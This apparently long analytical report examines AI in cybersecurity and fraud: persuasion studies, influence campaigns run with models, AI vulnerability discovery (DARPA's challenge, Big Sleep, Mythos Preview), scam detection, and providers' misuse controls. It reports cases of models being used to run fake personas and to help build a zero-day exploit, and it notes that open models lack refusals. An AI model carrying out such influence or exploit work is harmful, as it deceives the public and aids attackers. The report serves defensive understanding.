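Studies that pay participants also guarantee their attention. In the contest with experts, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would argue about tax policy for that long with an account they didn't know. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so a mediocre message on national television can have more effect than a brilliant one that 50 people see.

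Changes of opinion also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This limits a campaign meant to influence an election months away, but it offers little protection against fraud, where the victim only has to stay convinced until the payment goes through.

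### Coordinated personas

In February 2026 Google reported no "successful automation or any breakthrough capabilities" in the influence campaigns it had observed. Operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia used Gemini for research, writing and translation, much as they had a year earlier. Google had not found the resulting articles and images in circulation.

Hackenburg and colleagues warned in a 2025 study that small open models could become highly persuasive agents for "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior", in which groups of accounts pose as unconnected people while working together. They found that a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies.

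Google described what it had seen up to the end of 2025, while the researchers described what could happen, so both can be right. Google's finding does seem to conflict with Anthropic's 2025 case, in which Claude was already managing more than 100 personas. The word "successful" probably explains the difference, since Anthropic didn't show that the service influenced anyone.

Later cases automated more of the work. The operator in Bangladesh, for example, used one program to have Claude produce false stories in fixed batches and another to schedule the videos on YouTube far in advance. This needed very little supervision. But none of the cases shows a group of AI personas changing the opinions of a large number of real people.

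*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not effectively manage personas and networks by itself. The version with full safety training refused the tasks from the start. Anthropic has since released more capable models, which may need less direction, and refusals would not stop someone running an open model without such training.

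Coordinated personas might also persuade people in a way these experiments did not measure. A hundred accounts that seem to belong to neighbours or fellow voters could make an opinion look popular without arguing for it well. The experiments tested conversations with one opponent who made arguments, so they can't be used to estimate the strength of this effect, which could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

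Working together also makes accounts easier to catch. On 11 September 2025, the French agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The sites also used the same hosting, which let investigators trace about 70 apparently independent newsrooms to a single account.

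## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do

Many of the break-ins that agents carried out in 2026 began with a software flaw, which an attacker may be able to exploit without deceiving anyone. Software maintainers can use the same models as attackers to look for these flaws. If they fix what they find quickly enough, AI makes these break-ins harder.

Models now find software flaws much faster than people fix them. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 flaws in open-source software and knew of fixes for 629. Companies that repair their own code have done much better than volunteers.

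### What a defender does after finding a flaw

Attackers and defenders search for software flaws in much the same way. They study the code or feed a program unusual input, look for places where it behaves incorrectly, and then trigger the flaw to confirm it is real. A model that is good at this is useful to both, and nobody can tell from the code whether a request comes from an attacker or a defender.

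After a flaw is found, an attacker needs a working exploit and a target still running the flawed version. The defender has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, release it and get users to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, under which whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days. If a fix comes out within that time, they wait about 45 days after its release before publishing the details, so that users can update first.

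Installing a fix can be hard. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program and code library that thousands of other applications include to transfer data. Stenberg (2026) describes a meeting with a large American power company that had found an old copy of the library, with known flaws, on a Windows computer. The company asked him to update it, but he couldn't. Another application had installed the copy, and replacing it without knowing how that application's maker had built the copy would most likely cause a crash. The company first had to find out which application had installed it.

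Releasing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old code with the new. The exploit_agent system automates this comparison.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether software could find and fix flaws without human help. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran for two years and ended in August 2025 with a final between seven teams. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction.

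The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Each team's system scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and fixing them correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy. It could also score points for assessing bug reports and matching each fix to the right flaw. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results for all seven teams.

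| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the code | 63 | unknown |
| Found | 54 (86%) | 18 |
| Fixed | 43 (68%) | 11 |

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws and fixed 43. They therefore fixed 68% of all the flaws and 80% of those they found, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. A flaw counted as found if any of the seven systems found it, so each system alone may have fallen well short of these totals. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and fixed 25%. The improvement is large, but the final used different programs and more of them.

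The 18 real flaws the systems found were already in the software, unknown to the organisers. Finding them showed that the systems could do more than solve exercises, but nobody knows how many other real flaws they missed. All 11 fixes were for Java programs. The systems fixed none of the six real flaws in C, which is used in much of the internet's basic software, although they had fixed planted flaws in both languages at similar rates.

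DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that software makers pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison flatters the systems. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a proof, a fix, an assessed bug report or a matched set, so one flaw could involve several tasks. The same slides say that the final cost $359,000 in computing, including $82,000 for language models. Dividing that by the 54 flaws the teams fixed, 43 planted and 11 real, gives:

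359,000 ÷ 54 ≈ $6,600 per fixed flaw

This figure is probably too high for a single system, because seven teams were paying to work on the same flaws. It also leaves out the two years people spent building the systems. But the systems were fast, submitting a fix in 45 minutes on average.

DARPA then offered $1.4 million in further prizes for using the systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

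### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, had helped stop a real attack. The agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a small database engine that many other programs contain. Google's *A summer of security* says that only attackers had known of the flaw and that Google "was able to cut it off beforehand". Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

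Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing an exploit but could not work out which flaw it used, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit*. They passed the clues to the Big Sleep agent, which looked for the flaw. Combining threat intelligence with an agent's search is valuable because defenders learn which flaw is urgent. A model searching without such clues may find thousands of flaws that no attacker ever uses.

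The official record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), gives Big Sleep a smaller role. Google's entry names one of its analysts, Vlad Stolyarov, as the finder "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". It rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, or high, whereas Google's announcement called it critical. Google would not explain how it had foiled the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the attack was, or how Google knew that the attackers had this flaw.

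Fixing SQLite also did not fix every product that contains it. The same record lists two Siemens industrial products that stay vulnerable until their owners install Siemens' own updates.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that nobody, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. It added about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other companies developed similar models.

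In roughly the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Mozilla's result is the most informative because its developers fixed the flaws the model found. Anthropic withheld the details of most of the other flaws because they still needed fixing.

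In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. An attacker with access to the model would have had the same abilities as Mozilla.

OpenAI has made similar efforts. It sells a code-scanning tool called Codex Security, and in June 2026 an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with the company. Stenberg (2026) assumed that the engineer had used OpenAI's models. The engineer found 22 issues, one of which curl's developers had confirmed as a vulnerability by the time Stenberg wrote. A scan with Mythos Preview a month earlier had also found one vulnerability. These results are far too few to compare the two companies' models, especially as the later search covered code that others had just cleaned up.

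### More reports than fixes

Anthropic itself also used its models to scan open-source projects and publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, archived the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

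The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic doesn't know about every fix, and some of the flaws don't need one. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and says these may include false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its November totals after finding that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones. On the other hand, a fix counts as soon as the maintainers produce it, however few users have installed it.

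The queue before the reporting stage is even longer. By November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or about one in six. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, which suggests that the models seldom flag flaws that don't exist. But the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The model seems worse at judging how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Some of this gap arises because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look worst, which are the ones Claude is most likely to have overrated. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck,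 also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes while its detailed ledger showed 202. He still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

People seem to limit the speed of repair more than technology does. In May, Anthropic said that business customers had used one of its publicly available models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those customers were repairing their own code with their own staff, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws not yet fixed, which were the great majority.

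### The curl project's change of view

In posts about curl, Stenberg reports that the bug bounty it ran from 2019 led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Over 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Many people were sending in "AI slop", plausible reports of flaws that a model had made up, and each could take the small team a long time to disprove.

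LWN describes how curl's maintainer tried to stop bad AI-generated bug reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 he ended the bounty. Curl seems to have suffered more than most projects, since comparable open-source bounty programmes had seen little or no increase in reports.

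By April the false reports had largely disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that nearly every report now involved AI and that 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Together these figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities as in 2025:

2 × 15% ÷ 5% = 6

Reports that did not describe a vulnerability had also risen, by roughly 80%, though more of them now identified some other real bug. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

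But Stenberg was not impressed by Mythos Preview. In May someone with access to the model scanned curl's code and sent him a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". In the same post he wrote that AI tools were far better at finding flaws than any earlier code analyser. Other AI tools, including Codex Security, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in less than a year. Those fixes probably explain much of the difference between his experience and Mozilla's, because the easier bugs were already gone when Mythos Preview scanned the code.

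The accurate reports burdened the team more than the false ones because the team could not dismiss them. By late May, more than one was arriving each day, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever before. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest.

In September, Anthropic's scanner found the most serious flaw in curl in nearly three years. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg says the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Users still waited from 15 September to 14 October for the fix, even though the project takes security very seriously and treated the flaw as an emergency.

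The scanner then reported 45 vulnerabilities at once in November. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was wrong and suggested a fix that would have created the flaw it described. Most of the reports concerned situations that no user had ever run into. Stenberg said that curl might leave the programme if this continued.

Since 26 October the project has handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix reaches users. Stenberg acknowledged the risk and saw no way to avoid it.

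### The November 2026 outages

Banks and government agencies have to install fixes while keeping their systems running. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had technical failures within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the US government saw no indication that the latest failures were connected or that attackers had caused them. They add that AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations are racing to fix the flaws that AI tools find, and rushed fixes can cause other faults.

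Officials and security experts thought a surge in software patches was probably a major factor in recent tech outages, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in one month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, said emergency fixes can reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. They also change components that many other programs depend on, so one mistake can spread.

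The explanation that AI-driven fixes caused the outages is plausible, but nobody has established it for the outages as a group. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade, which isn't necessarily a security fix. The most direct evidence is second-hand. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, cites another outlet's anonymous sources, who said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that AI-driven fixes were responsible.

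Much of the hurry to install fixes may be unnecessary. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The true share is higher, since some attacks go unnoticed. An organisation that could tell which flaws attackers were likely to use could fix those at once and take the time to test the other fixes properly. Maintainers make those flaws harder to pick out when they overrate the severity of their own flaws or rely on a model that does.

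### A criminal zero-day probably developed with AI

Delay has risks too, because criminals also use AI to look for flaws. On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals working together had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

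Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained tutorial-style explanations, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, because a person could have discovered it and then asked a model for the code.

The type of flaw makes it more believable that AI found it. The tool's developer had written an exception that defeated the security check, but the code ran without any visible error. Older scanning tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe data handling. A language model can infer what the developer meant the check to do and notice that the exception contradicts it.

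The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password. It would have been most useful to criminals who had phished or bought passwords, because the second proof of identity normally stops them. A software flaw can therefore make deceiving people more profitable.

Google did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini and did not name another model. Google also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thought this gave the group a larger stock of working exploits than it could practically have built without AI.

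### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have a large advantage because a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. Developers can also search new code for flaws before they release it, when no user is at risk. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity adviser who now works for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that AI was a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers, pointing out that it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. That supports her view only if they can also fix ten times as many, which has not happened in open-source software.

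Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw that still works. Suppose an attacker knows of *k* flaws, any of which would let him in, and the defender has fixed a share *f* of all such flaws without knowing which ones the attacker has. The chance that at least one still works is:

1 − fᵏ

If the attacker has ten flaws (*k* = 10) and the defender has fixed 90% of all flaws (*f* = 0.9), the chance that at least one of the ten still works is 65%. The defender must fix 99% to lower that chance to about 10%. A model that finds more flaws for the attacker raises *k* immediately, but *f* rises only after somebody has written and installed the fixes.

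This calculation is too pessimistic for the defender because it assumes that the two sides find different flaws by chance. People with similar models often find the same flaws. Stenberg receives detailed duplicate reports, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If the overlap is large, a defender who searches first and fixes quickly removes many of the flaws that an attacker would have found. The overlap also makes slow fixes more dangerous, because somebody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

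Defenders would also gain in the long run if the supply of flaws began to run out. Stenberg mentions the suggestion that AI searches will plateau within a few years, as an earlier technique of feeding programs random input did. But he notes that the tools are still improving and that developers add new flaws as they change the code. His own project gives reason for caution, because its worst flaw in years turned up after at least four AI tools had examined the code.

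A restricted release helps defenders only while attackers lack comparable models. Stenberg thinks all modern models are good at finding flaws, and Anthropic agrees that publicly available models can find many, though not the most sophisticated ones. The criminals in Google's report succeeded with a model other than Gemini. Project Glasswing's head start therefore probably mattered most for finding difficult flaws and turning them into working exploits.

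Some attackers exploit flaws before fixes exist. The journalist Nicole Perlroth, whom McAfee quotes, wrote that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the flaw was made public. A few zero-days that attackers used secretly for months could lower that average a lot, so it doesn't show that most attacks start before disclosure. Installing fixes faster cannot stop an attack on a flaw that has no fix, so defenders have to find such flaws first, as Google says it did with SQLite.

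The balance therefore probably differs from one piece of software to another. Mozilla has paid developers, a model that searches its code and a browser that can update itself, so it probably gains more than its attackers do. The power company with the forgotten copy of curl gains very little from better searches, because the fixes already exist and it can't install them. Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, after a risky period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them. In November 2026, Anthropic's count of reported flaws without a known fix was about three times the May figure.

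## Detecting deception and blocking misuse

No equivalent of a software patch protects people from believing a false message, so defenders have to catch the deception when the attacker asks a model for help, when the message reaches its target, or when a security team reviews it.

In tests, models catch most scams. False alarms are the bigger problem, because nearly all mail and phone calls are legitimate. The best measured gains so far come from security teams using AI to sort reports and alerts already flagged as suspicious. AI companies can stop an attack before it starts, but only if the attacker uses their models and looks different from an ordinary customer.

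### Filters for email and text messages

Conventional filters check for known bad senders, links and wording. A language model can also assess whether a request makes sense, which should help against tailored messages that contain none of these.

In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) tested four models on 175,430 scam exchanges that Reddit users posted as screenshots, and on a public collection of ordinary chats. Meta's open model LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the ordinary chats. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. A model trained specifically to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of the ordinary chats, too many for it to be useful as a filter.

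The 0.5% figure is probably an underestimate for everyday use. People chatting about general topics rarely sound like a bank or a delivery company, and genuine messages from those senders are the ones a filter is most likely to mistake for scams.

The models were good at recognising scams that follow a template, such as fake road-toll notices. They did worst on "wrong number" scams, which begin with a harmless text and turn into a long conversation. Checking links helped little. Of 31,288 links in the scam messages, only about a tenth had ever been flagged by any of more than 70 antivirus engines, though some of the unflagged links led to WhatsApp or another legitimate service.

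AI-written phishing may be harder to filter than phishing written by people. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences with its own benchmark, compared ten detectors using a score that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. Nine did worse on AI-written messages, and the best one's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The human and AI messages came from different collections, so authorship may not explain the whole drop. But in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, Claude detected 97.25% of phishing emails, including all the AI-written ones.

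In the benchmark, appeals to authority or friendliness help separate phishing from legitimate mail when people write both, but much less when models do, because models make legitimate mail more persuasive too. This may partly explain the drop. As more people use AI for ordinary correspondence, a persuasive tone will probably become a weaker warning sign.

A filter could rely less on tone if it compared each message with the recipient's normal mail. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) describes a system that retrieves a few of the recipient's earlier legitimate emails and looks up the reputation of any links before a model classifies the message. This added context is meant to reduce false alarms, which were too frequent when models worked alone.

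Some people now let agents manage their inboxes. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found that agents that caught every phishing email from older collections could still miss many newer, adapted ones.

### Warnings during a phone call

A phone scam leaves little time to intervene, since the victim may pay before hanging up. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a feature that analyses calls on the phone itself and alerts the user if, for example, the caller asks for payment in gift cards. The feature is available on Pixel phones in 12 countries, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*.

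The feature is off by default, and Google's *Use Scam Detection* warns that it is "not 100% accurate". A journalist at Android Authority who tried an early version with a staged scam concluded that he would have been scammed. That is one anecdote about a test version, but a phone with the feature switched on may still fail to alert its user to a scam.

*It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models could detect scams during calls, using Chinese transcripts. The models caught 98 to 100% of the scams. On recordings of real calls, at least 94% of their warnings were correct. On invented calls that deliberately put suspicious words into innocent conversations, only 70 to 77% of warnings were correct for four of the five models. In one case, a model flagged a call because an airline agent mentioned a payment for changing a flight.

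Letting the models answer "uncertain" until they had more information reduced false alarms. For two models, the share of warnings that were correct rose from 70% to 83% and 85%. But the models then missed up to 10% of scams, and later warnings are less likely to arrive before the money is gone.

How a phone delivers its warnings also matters. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a Korean study, found that warnings throughout a scam call made people more suspicious, while a single alert had no significant effect compared with no alert. The participants knew in advance that a call might be fraudulent, so they were warier than most victims. A model trained on scam calls for the study had a false-alarm rate of 2%, compared with an average of 24% for commercial models. Special training can therefore help a great deal, even though the fraud model that Lu and Butler tested did poorly.

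To counter voice-cloning scams, Android has also warned users since June 2026 when someone appears to be faking a contact's phone number, according to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Android Fake Call Detection to Fight AI Voice Scams* (2026). Google's illustration shows the phone checking for an encrypted signal that verifies the caller. This check should remain effective longer than trying to recognise a synthetic voice, because better cloning doesn't help the scammer produce the signal. The check offers no protection when the call comes from a stranger.

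### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages a month, and one in 1,000 is a scam. It uses a filter with LLaMA 3.3's error rates from the Reddit test. The filter catches 93 of the 100 scams, but it also wrongly flags about 500 of the 99,900 legitimate messages (0.5%). Only 93 of its 593 warnings, or 16%, are correct.

In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are scams, *r* the share of scams the filter catches and *f* the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flags, then:

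share of warnings that are right = r·b ÷ (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the warnings in this company to be right. Catching the last seven scams would hardly change that share.

The next table also applies the formula to two other detectors. One is GPT-4 on the harder calls used by Shen and colleagues. The other is Jev, a commercial decision model. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) tested four systems on 1,500 emails, and Jev did best. The published scores imply that Jev wrongly flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate emails.

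| Detector | Scams caught | Legitimate items wrongly flagged | Warnings that are right if 1 in 100 is a scam | If 1 in 1,000 is a scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 on text messages | 93% | 0.5% | 65% | 16% |
| GPT-4 on harder calls | 100% | about 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Jev on emails | 98% | 38% | 3% | 0.3% |

The last two rows are too pessimistic for ordinary use. The calls were designed to cause false alarms, and the email test supplied only details such as the sender, subject and number of spelling errors, not the message text. But they show that a catch rate of 98% or 100% means little without the false-alarm rate.

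The same arithmetic applies to banks, though they can also look for unusual payments. CommBank (2026), Australia's Commonwealth Bank, says it uses AI to check more than 20 million payments a day and sends about 40,000 warnings, or roughly one for every 500 payments. It reports that customers' fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year and attributes much of the drop to AI. The bank made other changes over the same period, so the drop alone doesn't measure the AI's effect.

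### Bots that answer scammers

Some defenders use models that pose as victims and talk to scammers. CommBank (2025) announced thousands of these bots, run by the Australian company Apate.ai, to keep scammers busy and collect information about their methods. In Britain, the phone company Virgin Media O2 built "Daisy", a chatty fictional grandmother who often kept scammers on the line for 40 minutes, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank deploys AI bots with Aussie accents to trap scammers*.

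Calls that long seem to be exceptional. Stockhead's *Sydney start-up’s AI bots turn tables on phone scammers* reports that Apate's early work diverted more than 280,000 calls and wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time. That comes to about half a minute per call:

100 × 24 × 60 ÷ 280,000 ≈ 0.5 minutes

If scammers also use models to do the talking, wasting their time will matter less, but diverting a call will still protect the person who would have answered it.

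Finding out where the money goes is likely to be more valuable than wasting scammers' time. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system that emailed 2,638 addresses known to belong to scammers. Just under half replied. The system had a disclosure rate of about 32% for sensitive financial information, such as the bank accounts of money mules, and the operators passed what they learned to financial institutions. If Herley is right that the supply of mules limits this kind of crime, closing the mules' accounts should hurt scammers more.

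A person had to review every message before the system sent it, so it saved less labour than the word "bot" suggests. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that also kept people in charge and can maintain a conversation for weeks. In one 28-day exchange, the scammer asked to switch to another messaging app after five days, brought up Bitcoin investment over the next five and pushed a trading app on day 12. The researchers want such transcripts for training better detectors because they knew of no existing collection of complete long-running scams.

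### Sorting alerts in a security team

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their systems for signs of an attack. Software there raises an alert when activity matches a rule, for instance when an office computer contacts a suspicious server. An analyst then decides whether the alert points to an attack or something harmless, a task called alert triage. This means finding out whose computer it was, checking the server's reputation, searching the logs and writing a report. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but analysts still have to investigate them.

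Microsoft has published several studies of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security work. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites a randomised laboratory experiment in which people using the assistant finished security tasks 23% faster. The paper's own study used data from live operations to compare 89 organisations that adopted the assistant with 88 similar ones that did not.

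In the third month after adoption, the adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster than the comparison group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first two months. The published errors imply a 95% interval for the third month from less than 1% to about 51%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may have hired more analysts when they bought the assistant.

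### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, which analysts then have to read. Microsoft built an agent that sorts these reports, and *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested it with 167 professional analysts. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without AI, another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved.

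Sorting reported mail is easier than filtering an entire inbox because employees have already picked out suspicious emails, so a larger share are real attacks. About 12% of a random sample of reported emails were malicious. Even so, when analysts worked without AI, more than half of the emails they called malicious were harmless.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from the agent closing the emails it judged safe, so analysts never had to read them. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.53 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

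These headline results assume that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in the trial, but only 11 of those were malicious. In Microsoft's larger internal tests, its accuracy was closer to 80%. At that accuracy, the gain falls to five times as many malicious emails found per minute, which is still large. The team would then find 70% of the attacks, compared with 79% for analysts without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss of protection.

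To see how analysts handled the agent's mistakes, Bono gave some malicious emails a false "safe" verdict. Analysts who saw that verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% in the group without AI. He concludes that there is little point in having people check mail the agent marks as safe. People could instead check a sample of it without seeing the verdict, which would give them a chance to catch attacks the agent missed.

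### A university's home-made assistant

The most detailed study from outside the big vendors is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), in which two researchers worked as analysts on a university security team for about 14 months and built an agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports. The agent has read-only access, so a bad investigation wastes time but doesn't break a system.

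Six other analysts used the agent on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in 67%. The agent was often unsure about things the analysts knew to be ordinary. For example, fifteen alerts concerned a type of network connection that students on this campus commonly set up.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50% of their time. The estimate relies on how long analysts said the work normally took, and three people, who chose their own alerts, handled 100 of the 108. The estimate is roughly in line with Microsoft's figures but not precise enough to confirm them.

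Analysts used the agent far more once they could check its work. In its first four weeks, they gave it only three alerts, and one analyst repeated its searches by hand. The researchers then had the agent attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and analysts gave it another 105 alerts over the next two months.

They still never changed a "harmless" verdict to "malicious". The agent may have been right each time, but nobody independently rechecked those alerts, and Microsoft's trial shows that analysts tend to accept such a verdict even when it is wrong.

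### Blocking attackers at the source

AI companies can intervene before a model writes a deceptive message. They use classifiers, which automatically score requests and replies for signs of misuse, and investigators, who examine suspicious accounts and ban them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) say in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic used both methods to find the 832 accounts in their study. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks some requests immediately, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft.

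A ban removes an attacker's account, which is often easy to replace. Sharing what investigators learned can hinder the attacker for longer, because other companies can then look for the same servers and methods. Anthropic shares technical traces with governments and other companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI helped Microsoft investigate the hotel attacks.

Much of the work that attackers request from models also has legitimate uses, which is known as the dual-use problem. A tester hired to check a company's server for a known flaw can send a model the same request as an attacker. The difference is whether the server's owner agreed, and the model usually can't check that. If a provider blocks the request, it also stops the tester. Phishing emails pose a similar problem because companies need realistic examples to train their staff.

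Looking at a whole series of requests helps only partly. The spies in GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued attack techniques, and dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many. The spies stood out for how they linked the techniques together, which may become clear only after a provider has watched an operation for some time.

### Verified access for defenders

Providers have responded by asking some users to verify their identity. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company later expanded the program to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyze a compiled program without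 its source code.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program for work that could help either attackers or defenders, and it also gives restricted access through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

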